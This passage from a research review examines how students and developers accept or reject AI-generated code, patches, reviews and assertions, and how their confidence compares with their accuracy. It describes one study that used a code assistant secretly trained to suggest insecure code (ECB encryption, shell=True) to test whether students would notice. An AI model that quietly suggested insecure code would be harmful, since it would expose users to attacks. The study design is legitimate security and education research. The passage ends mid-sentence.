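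This is weak evidence that students who struggle accept more suggestions. The individual results show that the 24.5% average for students without difficulties includes the only student who ran out of time, who had five of the difficulties. Moving that student to the other group makes the averages 32.5% for those who struggled and 25.1% for those who didn't. Three struggling students who accepted about half of the suggestions account for the entire remaining gap. The other seven averaged 25%, the same as the students who had no difficulties.

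Prather and colleagues also didn't count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so the acceptance rates aren't rates of false acceptance. Three of the students without difficulties accepted about 30% of suggestions, and everything they accepted was what they needed. Prather and colleagues observe that the successful students were good at ignoring bad suggestions, which points to a better ability to tell good suggestions from bad rather than a general reluctance to accept them.

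Whether strugglers gain less depends on how gains are measured. Nine of the ten finished the program. In an earlier experiment with the same exercise but no AI, 11 of 31 students failed to finish, and all 11 realised that they couldn't solve it. Weaker students may therefore have gained the most in completed work, but not necessarily in understanding. One student copied a loop from ChatGPT, asked the researcher "How does a loop stop?" and went on to pass every test. Prather and colleagues think most of the strugglers came away with an "illusion of competence", since they described the AI as a tutor or a time-saver when it had supplied the solution. But the researchers compared two different classes and didn't test what either class had learned.

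Akçapınar (2024), in *AI chatbots in programming education*, measured more directly whether students accept wrong answers. Students took the same programming exam twice, first on their own and then with a GPT-based assistant. The average score rose from 48.33 to 74.47, though some of the improvement may have come from having seen the questions before. On one question, the assistant gave 36 students a wrong answer. Of these, 33 answered wrongly, and 22 pasted in the assistant's response despite its obvious error. The other three ignored it and answered correctly.

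That is a high rate of false acceptance, but it comes from a single question. Students who consult an assistant are also likely to be those who don't know the answer. They are therefore less able to check the assistant's answer, and some would have been wrong without it. The higher score isn't evidence of learning, because the students still had the assistant when they earned it.

### Students who distrust AI code and use it anyway

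General distrust of AI-generated code doesn't seem to protect students much. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, built a classroom system called Bifröst to compare students' opinions of this code with their behaviour. They surveyed 61 students in an undergraduate security class, 51 of whom had completed security coursework. Thirty-one said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code.

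The students then did two Python tasks with an assistant that the researchers had adapted from CodeGen 6.1B, a model far behind current ones, and secretly trained to suggest insecure code. For the encryption task, it suggested ECB mode, which turns identical blocks into identical encrypted blocks and so reveals patterns in the data. For the task on running system commands, it suggested the setting `shell=True`, which can let attackers add their own commands if the program passes on text they control. Both suggestions ran without errors.

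| | Encryption task | System command task |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the insecure code | 58 of 61 | 60 of 61 |
| Avoided it | 3 | 1 |

Of the 31 distrustful students, 28 submitted the insecure encryption. The other three were the only students to avoid it. Two of them had asked for a secure mode in their prompts, so they didn't need to spot a flaw in the assistant's code. The third saw the insecure suggestion and replaced it, and was also the only student to remove `shell=True` in the other task.

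The tasks didn't mention security, so Park and colleagues were measuring whether students would check for flaws without a reminder. Some students might have found these flaws if asked to look. The researchers also counted every submission with the flaw as acceptance of the suggestion. They had no comparison group using an unaltered assistant or no assistant, so it is unclear how many students would have chosen ECB mode on their own.

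The students in Amsterdam rejected about three quarters of the correct patches after an editor had pointed out a vulnerability, while nearly all of Park and colleagues' students accepted insecure code when nobody had mentioned security. The results aren't directly comparable, because the Amsterdam students were judging patches and Park's were writing new programs. Still, they suggest that novices' caution depends heavily on what they are told to look for. If so, it is a mistake to describe novices as generally too trusting or too suspicious.

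After the tasks, the students received a report that explained the flaws and revealed the deception. Among the 21 students whose earlier and later survey answers Park and colleagues could match, the number who distrusted the security of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15, an increase to be expected so soon after they learned that the assistant had been rigged. The students did no further programming task, so the study does not show whether they became better at catching insecure code.

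### Losing and regaining judgement in a long project

Short exercises can't show how months of relying on AI affect students' judgement. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria during a semester-long team project in late 2025. They conducted three surveys and held four focus groups with eight of the teams. The course encouraged students to try various AI tools, including Copilot and Gemini.

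Some students described handing over design decisions to AI first and then the code, until they could no longer evaluate what it produced. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". People normally get to know a codebase by building it, but these students got stuck in one they had created and did not understand, which made them depend on AI even more.

Other students kept or recovered their judgement. They said it depended on knowing the technologies the AI was working with, which some knew before the project and others learned during it. They also changed how they worked, for instance by having the AI proceed in small steps they could test and by editing its plans before it wrote any code. A more relaxed schedule in the second half of the project seems to have helped, as did a lecture and lab on working with AI.

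These accounts support the idea that knowledge protects reviewers, but they are only the students' own explanations. Cassee and colleagues didn't measure how often students accepted wrong code, so those who felt in control may have missed as many faults as the rest. The teaching team also excluded some teams from the focus groups, including ones with serious conflicts or members who hadn't contributed, and those teams may have relied on AI differently.

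## Controlled experiments comparing experienced and inexperienced developers

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign patches, labels or tools to participants, so the groups differ only by chance beforehand. They can't randomly assign experience. If professionals do better than students, their years at work may be the reason, but companies also try to hire the better students, and the two groups often take part under different conditions.

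Experienced developers may be more skilled, and so get more right with or without a machine's help. They may also be less susceptible, meaning that a bad patch or a misleading label does them less harm than it does a beginner. The dispute about over-trust is mostly about susceptibility. One of the early experiments on repair tools found a clear difference in skill but none in susceptibility.

### Fixing bugs with a machine's help

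For the 2014 paper *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues recruited 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Most of the Turk users were developers, and all had passed a short debugging test. Each participant tried to fix as many as five real bugs in two Java projects. For each bug, they saw either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches from repair tools. Both patches passed every test, but developers and students in an earlier survey had found one more acceptable than the other. The researchers then checked whether each participant's fix did the same thing as the original developers' fix.

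Participants with more than the average 4.4 years of Java experience fixed the bug 60% of the time when they knew only which method was faulty, 76% of the time with the more acceptable patch and 45% of the time with the less acceptable one. Both patches changed the success rate of less experienced participants in the same directions, but by more. The more acceptable patch raised their rate from 44% to 74%, almost matching the experienced group. Overall, each additional year of Java experience multiplied the odds of a correct fix by about 1.13.

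More experienced developers tended to be more skilled. But Tao and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the patches depended on years of Java experience (p = 0.55), or that students, engineers and Mechanical Turk users reacted to the patches differently (p = 0.57).

This doesn't show that experienced people are equally susceptible. The participants submitted 337 fixes, only 112 of them after seeing the worse patch, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference between groups. Even across all participants, the harm from the worse patch wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). The engineers' results are also hard to compare with the students', because the students worked in a supervised room and the engineers online.

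The experiment also measured something slightly different from false acceptance. Participants who recognized the bad patch but couldn't write a good one counted as failures, just like those who submitted the bad patch unchanged. The "more acceptable" patches weren't always correct, either. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen et al., 2019) reports that they correctly repaired only three of the five bugs.

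Cambronero and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that was closer to the task of choosing a patch. They gave six doctoral students at MIT five machine-generated patches for each of two bugs, one in an image library and one in the programming language PHP. For each bug, all five patches passed the tests but only one was correct. The researchers warned the students that passing patches could be wrong, but didn't mention that one was right. Of the 12 fixes the students handed in, seven were patches from the list, one was a slightly altered patch and four were their own. Most of the patches they picked were wrong, and they produced about as many correct fixes as six other students who had seen only the faulty line.

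The researchers asked everyone to rate their knowledge of 42 concepts in the C language, and classed anyone who claimed to be expert in at least 25 as an expert. They used this only to balance the groups and never compared experts with the rest. Still, four of the six students with patches were experts by this measure, so experts made two thirds of the fixes in a group that mostly chose badly. This suggests that knowing a language well isn't enough to pick out the right patch in unfamiliar code, although six people are too few to establish much.

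Screen recordings show part of the reason. The students spent 21% of their time looking at the patches, and only about 3% on two patches that switched off a whole branch of the program. One of those two was the correct patch for the PHP bug. The master's students in Amsterdam were also wary of patches that removed code. Reviewers who have to pick a patch from a list will accept a wrong one if they dismiss the correct one because it looks drastic.

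Language models have since replaced these tools. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), 25 programmers tried to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers can specify exactly what each piece of code must achieve. A program prover then checks mathematically whether the code achieves it. Ten programmers could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 worked without AI. Programmers with less than five years of experience solved clearly more problems with the model than without it, while more experienced programmers did somewhat better without it.

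The experienced programmers also used the model much less. On average, they sent it 4.9 prompts and used its output 0.9 times, compared with 25 prompts and 10 uses for the less experienced. The figure of 10 uses comes from a handful of people, one of whom pasted the model's code 18 times. Huang and colleagues suspect that long practice in a language gives programmers an instinct for spotting a model's false but confident answers.

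Experienced programmers may be better at recognising bad advice, but the experiment by Huang and colleagues can't confirm it. The prover showed everyone whether a fix was right, so nobody had to judge a patch that looked fine but wasn't. Programmers who need less help will also copy less code, whether or not they are better at recognising bad advice. With so few participants, Huang and colleagues sensibly left out detailed statistical analysis.

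### Labels that name a machine

Reviewers usually know whether a patch came from a machine, and this can change how much evidence they want before accepting it. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) showed repairs to C programs to 51 programmers with an average of eight years' programming experience. Some saw repairs by an experienced programmer called "Bill", while the others saw repairs by GenProg, an early tool that copies, deletes and replaces lines of a program until it passes its tests. The programmers were willing to use 76% of the human repairs but only 41% of GenProg's.

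These rejections show that the programmers were cautious, but can't show whether they could tell correct patches from wrong ones, because the set contained no clearly wrong patches. GenProg's repairs closely matched ones that experts had already rated correct or at least viable. The programmers also may not have been reacting to the label, since the two groups saw different code. GenProg's repairs often look odd, and they drew 81 negative remarks about their clarity, compared with 53 for the human repairs.

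Alarcon and colleagues wanted to improve on a 2019 experiment in which GenProg produced every repair, but half of the participants believed that a programmer named Bill had written them. The older design has two advantages for studying experience: only the named author of the repairs differed, and the researchers ran it once with students and once with professionals. Each participant reviewed five repairs, rating the repairs' trustworthiness out of 7 and their own willingness to trust the repairer out of 5.

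| | 24 students | 24 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average programming experience | 6.3 years | 16.1 years |
| Trustworthiness of the repairs | 4.87 if "GenProg", 3.44 if "Bill" | No significant difference |
| Trust in GenProg, before and after | 2.76, then 2.88 | 2.73, then 2.46 |
| Trust in Bill, before and after | 3.31, then 2.10 | 3.38, then 1.83 |
| Effect of the label on willingness to use a repair | Not significant | Not significant |

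The students rated the same repairs as more trustworthy when they thought a machine had made them, and the professionals showed no significant difference. Each result compares 12 people with 12 others, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect differed between students and professionals, so they haven't shown that the groups differ or that experience removes a bias toward machine-made repairs.

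The similarities between the two groups are more convincing than the differences. In both, trust in Bill fell sharply as participants read the strange repairs attributed to him, while trust in GenProg hardly changed, perhaps because participants didn't expect a tool to write like a person. Although the label affected stated trust, it had no significant effect on which repairs either group would use.

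The two groups may have read the repairs differently. The students spent less time on each successive repair, even though the later ones were more complicated, while the professionals didn't speed up significantly. Steady attention should help reviewers catch wrong patches, but the experiment couldn't test this because the researchers treated all five repairs as successful.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 brain-imaging experiment by a different Huang and colleagues, in which software engineers rejected patches more often if a label attributed them to a machine. The engineers also admitted to a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. As with Alarcon's programmers, this shows caution but not necessarily an ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones.

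The penalty for using AI may depend less on reviewers' programming experience than on their experience with AI. Butler and colleagues also describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves, whose penalty was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had.

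Butler and colleagues' own experiment fits that pattern. They asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code themselves, to review four pieces of code each. They randomly varied whether the accompanying message disclosed that the author had used AI. The disclosure made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or its author. The estimated penalty to the author's perceived competence was 0.03 standard deviations, and the interval around it excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found.

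The two studies don't prove that using AI removes the penalty, since the companies differ in many other ways. Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the disclosure, which was a single sentence. Among the reviews with optional written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had used it, and 7 of 236 when the author hadn't. The disclosure also presented AI as a human author's assistant, so the result may not apply to patches that a coding agent produces alone.

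Losing the penalty against AI code may not make someone a better reviewer. People who use AI every day might treat its code like anyone else's because they know how reliable it is, or because they have got used to it and stopped checking. Both would lead to the same ratings, so researchers would have to count how many wrong patches each group accepts to tell them apart.

### The author's rank

A second label in Butler and colleagues' experiment, the author's seniority, did affect the ratings. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code an invented author, who was either a principal engineer or a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade in the study. The participating engineers rated code from a "principal" as better written, more readable and more secure. It scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the combined code rating, which would lift an average piece of code from the 50th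 to about the 56th percentile. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.18 standard deviations higher.

Many machine-generated fixes reach the reviewer under the name of the engineer who ran the tool, so a principal engineer who submits an agent's patch without much checking may get an easier review than a junior engineer who submits the same patch.

Butler and colleagues found no significant difference in the bias between junior and senior reviewers, although senior engineers might be expected to show less of it because they have less reason to be impressed by a senior title. They call the bias universal in their sample, which goes a little too far. Judging by the width of their published intervals, the comparison between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.19 standard deviations either way, slightly more than the bias itself. Even with 447 engineers, the data don't rule out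 that one of the groups had hardly any bias.

The main limitation is that Butler and colleagues measured ratings, not bugs found. A reviewer might score a principal engineer's code more generously and still report every fault in it. The number of comments reviewers left didn't depend on the author's rank, which is a little reassuring, but that count includes remarks about variable names as well as comments about serious bugs.

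Someone could still use the experiment's data to compare how often junior and senior engineers detect bugs, by marking which review comments identified one. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, four in one and two in each of the others, and the engineers reviewed these three 1,341 times, far more than in any other experiment here. The analysis would have to account for the earlier participants, who didn't have to leave comments. The one piece without planted bugs could give an idea of false alarms, but a single example wouldn't be enough to measure reliably how well engineers tell buggy code from correct code.

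*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37 students that varied the rank of the patch author. The experiment apparently first appeared in 2024. Each student reviewed six patches to a Java charting project while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The author was either a senior developer on $100 an hour or a developer on $40 an hour. The students spread their attention differently across the code depending on the author, but they accepted similar shares of patches from seniors and juniors (54% and 57%) and judged them with similar accuracy (68% and 65%).

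The priority of the patch had more effect. The students spent 449 seconds on a patch when its priority was "high" and 406 when it was "low", and they rated the overall quality of high-priority patches higher. Their accuracy was 70% for high priority and 63% for low, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the students said that urgency didn't influence their decisions.

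Butler and colleagues think their engineers reacted to rank and the students didn't because professionals work in a hierarchy and learn to judge expertise by title. If so, working life makes reviewers more susceptible to this cue. But the students' ratings also generally favoured the senior author, though not significantly. With only 222 ratings, Yabesi and colleagues would probably have missed a bias as small as the one at Microsoft, so students and professionals may well share it.

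### When a model has already reviewed the code

A machine-generated review can also influence reviewers. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who had all worked in industry and had been programming for 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10. The researchers planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. Some were logic errors, such as converting a number to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16. Most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that didn't match the code.

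The developers completed 72 reviews. They wrote a third of them from scratch and started another third from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard. They started the remaining third from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves but presented it as machine-generated to see how people would treat a near-perfect tool.

| Starting point | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
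|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. Their reviews became longer, but most of the added issues were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2 while GPT-4's additional issues averaged 1.6. With GPT-4's review, the developers found no more of the planted issues than without it, saved no time, and were no more confident.

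The review didn't help, which is surprising because it already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did from scratch, and their findings had been unrelated to GPT-4's, together they would have caught about 71% of the issues (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). The realistic figure is lower, because people and models probably find many of the same easy issues, but it should still be above 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had flagged and barely searched the rest. The line counts support this, since developers who started from scratch commented on more of the code and differed more from one another.

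The estimate is rough: by the published margins, GPT-4's review could have either halved or doubled the odds of finding a given planted issue. But the developers also stayed close to the complete review, which resembles the complacency researchers have found in pilots and other operators of automated systems.

Tufano and colleagues included years of programming experience in their statistical model and found no relation to the chance of spotting a planted issue. For ten extra years of experience, their figures are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 30% higher odds. The model has no term for whether GPT-4's review steered experienced developers less than others, so the result concerns their skill at finding issues, not their susceptibility to the review. The experiment also had no real beginners for comparison, and participants listed issues in a program instead of accepting or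 rejecting a fix.

GPT-4's reviews are weak by current standards. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. The best agent caught 47.7% of the bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July. If reviewers still follow the machine as closely as Tufano's developers did, they will now catch more bugs, just as those developers caught nearly everything when the review was complete, but they will miss the bugs that the agent missed. Yang and colleagues found that agents do worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of the code. An experienced reviewer's own search would be most valuable for these bugs, so it would be a serious loss if the agent's review discouraged it.

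### Skill and susceptibility

The argument that experience protects reviewers rests on their greater skill. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, experienced programmers who saw the worse patch still fixed 45% of the bugs, about the same as less experienced programmers who saw no patch (44%). The bad patch lowered the experienced group's success rate by 15 percentage points, but that may not matter to someone choosing a reviewer if the group still does as well as less experienced programmers working without a patch.

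Expertise could plausibly help because seeing that a patch is wrong requires some idea of what the right code would do, and people who can write the correct fix have one. The cabin baggage screeners clearly outdid the students, which shows that professional practice can go with much better discrimination, but unlike programmers, screeners practise one narrow task all day. Writing a fix and recognising a wrong one are also different abilities, as Cambronero's self-rated experts found when they faced five patches that all passed.

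The argument that experts also over-trust machines rests on how easily they are misled. Tao and colleagues tested whether bad patches affected experienced programmers less, and Butler and colleagues tested whether job titles affected senior engineers less. Neither found a smaller effect. The professionals in Tufano's study had a median of ten years' experience, yet a mediocre review still determined where they looked. A bad patch can also hurt experts' results more, because it can stop them from fixing a bug they would otherwise have fixed, while beginners who would have failed anyway can't do any worse.

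This case has its own weakness, because most of the participants were not beginners. All of Tufano's had programmed for at least three years, and only a tenth of Butler's were at the lowest job level. If resistance to bad patches levels off after about four years, as skill did in the study of 65 professional developers, a comparison among experienced people will find no difference, even if newcomers would do much worse.

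None of these researchers had junior and senior developers accept or reject the same mix of correct and wrong machine-generated patches and then reported a d′ for each group. Without that, the two cases are hard to weigh against each other, but they don't conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experienced reviewer normally accepts 20% of wrong patches and a beginner 50%, and that a reassuring label adds 15 points to both. The experienced reviewer would then accept 35% and the beginner 65%. Giving the review to the experienced person would prevent many false acceptances, but the label would still add 15 points.

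## Studies of reviewers' confidence and accuracy

Reviewers who mistake a wrong patch for a correct one will approve it if they feel sure, but if they have doubts, they may first run the program again or ask a colleague. Experience might make reviewers better at sensing when they could be wrong, or it might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### Measuring calibration

Well-calibrated reviewers are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the percentage of judgements that were right. If a reviewer judges 20 patches, claims to be 90% sure on average and gets 14 (70%) right, the overconfidence is 20 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

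A reviewer who is 70% sure about every patch and right about 70% of them gets a result of zero, which means no overconfidence, but their stated confidence can't be used to tell which decisions are mistakes. Researchers therefore also check whether people are more confident when they are right. One measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong answer of their own, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that it distinguishes them perfectly.

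In experiments, programmers often rate their confidence on a scale instead of giving a percentage. These ratings only rank levels of confidence, so a 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80%. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a participant might use 0 for 50% and 5 for certainty, which would make a 4 mean 90%. On a scale that starts at 1, a 4 is three quarters of the way up. Two people who both choose 4 may mean different things by it.

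In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) reduced this problem by giving each step of their scale a range of percentages. Their 72 participants wrote a Python function with ChatGPT and predicted how well it would do on 33 hidden tests. Those who started without a written specification expected about 57.5% of the tests to pass, and 34.7% did, so they were overconfident by 23 points. Another group first had to write down everything the function must and must not do, including edge cases. They expected only about 43% of the tests to pass, but 65.5% did.

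The full specification replaced 23 points of overconfidence with 22 points of underconfidence, so calibration hardly improved, though Onagh and Nayebi say it did. The detailed list probably gave people more reasons for doubt, which would make false acceptance less likely but false rejection more likely. Some of the overconfidence in the first group may also reflect the tests, which covered plausible rules that the task description hadn't stated.

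### Programmers judging model-written assertions

The most direct evidence on how confidence relates to accuracy in judging generated code comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks that a condition holds at some point in a program and stops the program with an error if it doesn't. These assertions described the results of 26 short functions, which participants were to assume worked. Each function had one correct assertion and one that would raise an error on a correct result. Each participant judged ten assertions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

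The wrong assertion that was hardest to detect tested a function that returns the values two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The assertion rebuilt the answer from the first list but did not remove repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion passes only if the result is [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion called it wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version called it correct. One such counterexample proves an assertion wrong, so the answer key was more reliable than the labels that professionals disagreed on in Le and colleagues' study.

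Overall, the participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the wrong ones. Kaufman and colleagues summarise the gap as an odds ratio of 2.94. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- Correct assertions: 73.9 ÷ 26.1 ≈ 2.83
- Wrong assertions: 49.0 ÷ 51.0 ≈ 0.96
- Odds ratio: 2.83 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 2.95, which matches the published figure apart from rounding

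Participants were about one and a half times as likely to be right about a correct assertion (73.9 ÷ 49.0), not three times as likely.

Treating all the participants as one reviewer gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about +0.3. The master's students who judged security patches in Amsterdam had a similar d′, but they rejected nearly everything, while these programmers leaned towards accepting. With the same d′ and no bias, the programmers would have been right about 62% of the time on both kinds of assertion. The gap between 74% and 49% is therefore due to their readiness to accept, and their mediocre overall accuracy to how poorly they could tell the two kinds apart.

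Participants' confidence averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether they judged it rightly or not, and none of these differences was significant. It is fairer to compare this confidence with their overall accuracy of about 61% than with their 49% accuracy on wrong assertions, because they didn't know which assertions were wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated person who was 62% sure of every answer would look overconfident on the wrong assertions and underconfident on the correct ones. How overconfident the participants were overall depends on what they meant by a 4. It is more worrying that people who accepted a wrong assertion felt about as sure as people who caught one, and this result doesn't depend on how they interpreted the scale.

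Response times did differ on wrong assertions. Participants who rejected them took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted them took 97. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). Looking longer may have helped participants find errors, or those who suspected an error may have spent extra time confirming it.

### How the programmers checked

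Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Most of the time they read the description of the function first and then checked the code against it. They used five strategies:

- comparing the assertion with the function, one condition at a time
- tracing how data moves through the assertion
- trying an example that should pass
- trying an example that should fail
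- going by intuition

Comparing an assertion's conditions with those in the description works well when a wrong assertion leaves one out. One participant noticed at once that an assertion never checked for whole numbers. The comparison works less well on the assertion about shared values, which mentions every condition in the description but gets one wrong. A wrong patch can be hard to catch for the same reason, since a reviewer who checks it against the bug report will find code related to each point.

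Looking for a failing example should be the best protection against this, but the programmers mostly did so after becoming suspicious. They used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. However, intuition may not have caused the mistakes, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard.

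### Explanations and confidence

Language models usually explain the code they write, and Kaufman and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to see whether explanations help. Each assertion came with one of four kinds of comment or with none.

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 seconds |
| Exact | Describes just what the assertion checks | 115 seconds |
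| Over-specified | Adds a requirement that the assertion doesn't check | 110 seconds |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement that the assertion checks | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | Adds one requirement and leaves out another | 105 seconds |

The researchers had predicted that comments would improve accuracy, but even exact comments brought no significant improvement over no comment. Participants did spend longer on the task, however.

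Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments. The odds of a right answer were 42% lower than with exact comments, which implies an accuracy of roughly two thirds for the exact ones. Confidence was 4.25 with under-specified comments and 3.99 with no comment. The paper's abstract refers to "low-quality explanations" in general, but these results concern only the under-specified kind. Because the drop in accuracy is relative to exact comments and the rise in confidence is relative to no comment, good comments may raise confidence just as much.

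The drop in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.037, with no correction for the number of comparisons) than the rise in confidence, which is supported by similar effects outside programming. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from language models. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations did help, by showing people where their reasoning differed from the model's.

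Experience doesn't seem to stop explanations from influencing programmers. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, 173 programmers received AI-generated solutions to a JavaScript problem, some with comments and some without. The comments affected how closely the programmers' own submissions followed the AI's code, regardless of expertise. However, this measures adoption rather than error, since a programmer may copy a correct solution.

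### Experience, and the step from assertions to patches

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. About half of the assertions were wrong, so a difference in caution alone would have changed overall accuracy very little, and the result mostly concerns the ability to tell correct assertions from wrong ones. The null result is weak, however. The paper gives no estimates that would show how large an advantage the data rule out, and no separate figures for the professionals, who made up two thirds of the group. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience and their average age was 27, so few can have been veterans. The paper also doesn't report whether experienced participants were more confident.

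The task resembles patch review in that somebody has to decide whether a plausible piece of logic does what a description requires in every case, including cases nobody has listed. Wrong assertions also matter directly to patch reviewers, because the tests that come with a patch are largely assertions.

But the 49% isn't a reliable estimate of how many wrong patches programmers catch. Patch reviewers may do better because they can usually run the program and see which lines changed, and they often know the project. Many programmers are also less used to writing logical assertions than to changing code. But reviewers may do worse because a patch can break something in a distant file, while the functions in this study were short and stood alone. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make matters worse, which is reasonable but untested. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy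 seems more likely to apply to patch review than any particular percentage, because it also appears in tasks unrelated to code.

### When confidence and accuracy rise together

Reviewers can reasonably be more confident when they have better evidence. In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested iFix, a tool that runs a program with each of several candidate patches and lists the values of its variables side by side.

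One bug in the study came from a Java mathematics library. A function multiplied the sizes of two samples and stored the result as an `int`, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. With 1,500 values in each sample, a later step multiplied 2,250,000 by 3,001, which exceeded the limit and produced a negative number, and the program then tried to take its square root. The correct patch stores the first product as a `double`, which can hold larger numbers. The repair tool CURE generated 33 patches that passed every test. One of them replaced the product of the sample sizes with twice their sum plus two, and it passed because the test only required the final result to be above 0.1. In iFix's table, a programmer can see the negative value appear and work out where it came from.

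Twenty students and eight professional developers each repaired three bugs: one with iFix, one with InPaFer (an older tool that narrows down patches by asking questions) and one by going through the list of patches unaided. They had 20 minutes per bug.

| | Unaided | InPaFer | iFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct patch in time | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Felt confident in their patch | 7 | 10 | 21 |
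| Average time (minutes) | 11.8 | 11.1 | 7.5 |

Accuracy rose with confidence. Eight people failed unaided but succeeded with iFix, and nobody did the reverse, which is unlikely to be chance. Only two more people succeeded with iFix than with InPaFer. Wang and colleagues say that confidence was 50% higher with iFix than unaided, but they calculated this from median ratings, treating the ratings as amounts, as if 4 out of 5 meant 80%.

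If anything, the unaided participants seem to have been underconfident, since far more of them were right than felt sure. Consistent with this, 21 of the 28 kept comparing the correct patch with others after noticing it. Those who did so unaided or with InPaFer spent an average of 3.4 minutes comparing. One explained that they could not "responsibly accept a patch" they did not understand.

Every list in the experiment contained a correct patch, so the experiment did not test the hardest situation for a reviewer. Programmers who know that a right answer exists can look for the best candidate, and a table of differences is ideal for that. When an agent submits a single wrong patch, the reviewer may have nothing to compare it with. A clear display of the patch's behaviour might then make the reviewer more confident without good reason.

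Students with more than five years of programming experience finished about 36% sooner with iFix than those with two to five years, and were faster by a similar margin unaided. With InPaFer they took 19% longer, apparently because they insisted on looking at more patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues don't break down accuracy or confidence by experience, and accuracy with iFix was already at its maximum.

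### Are experts better calibrated?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis bases the warning about junior programmers on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task tend to overrate themselves most because judging a performance takes the same skills as producing one. Part of this pattern can arise by chance, because some of the lowest scorers were just unlucky on the day and their self-ratings won't have fallen to match.

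*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect persists when people work with AI. In the first of two experiments, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. They were 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones. In the second experiment, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group without AI.

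| Second experiment | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People scored higher with ChatGPT, but they overestimated their performance just as much without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found that AI use had no significant effect on the accuracy of self-assessment, though its participants underestimated their scores.

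To separate the Dunning–Kruger effect from general overconfidence, Fernandes and colleagues fitted this model:

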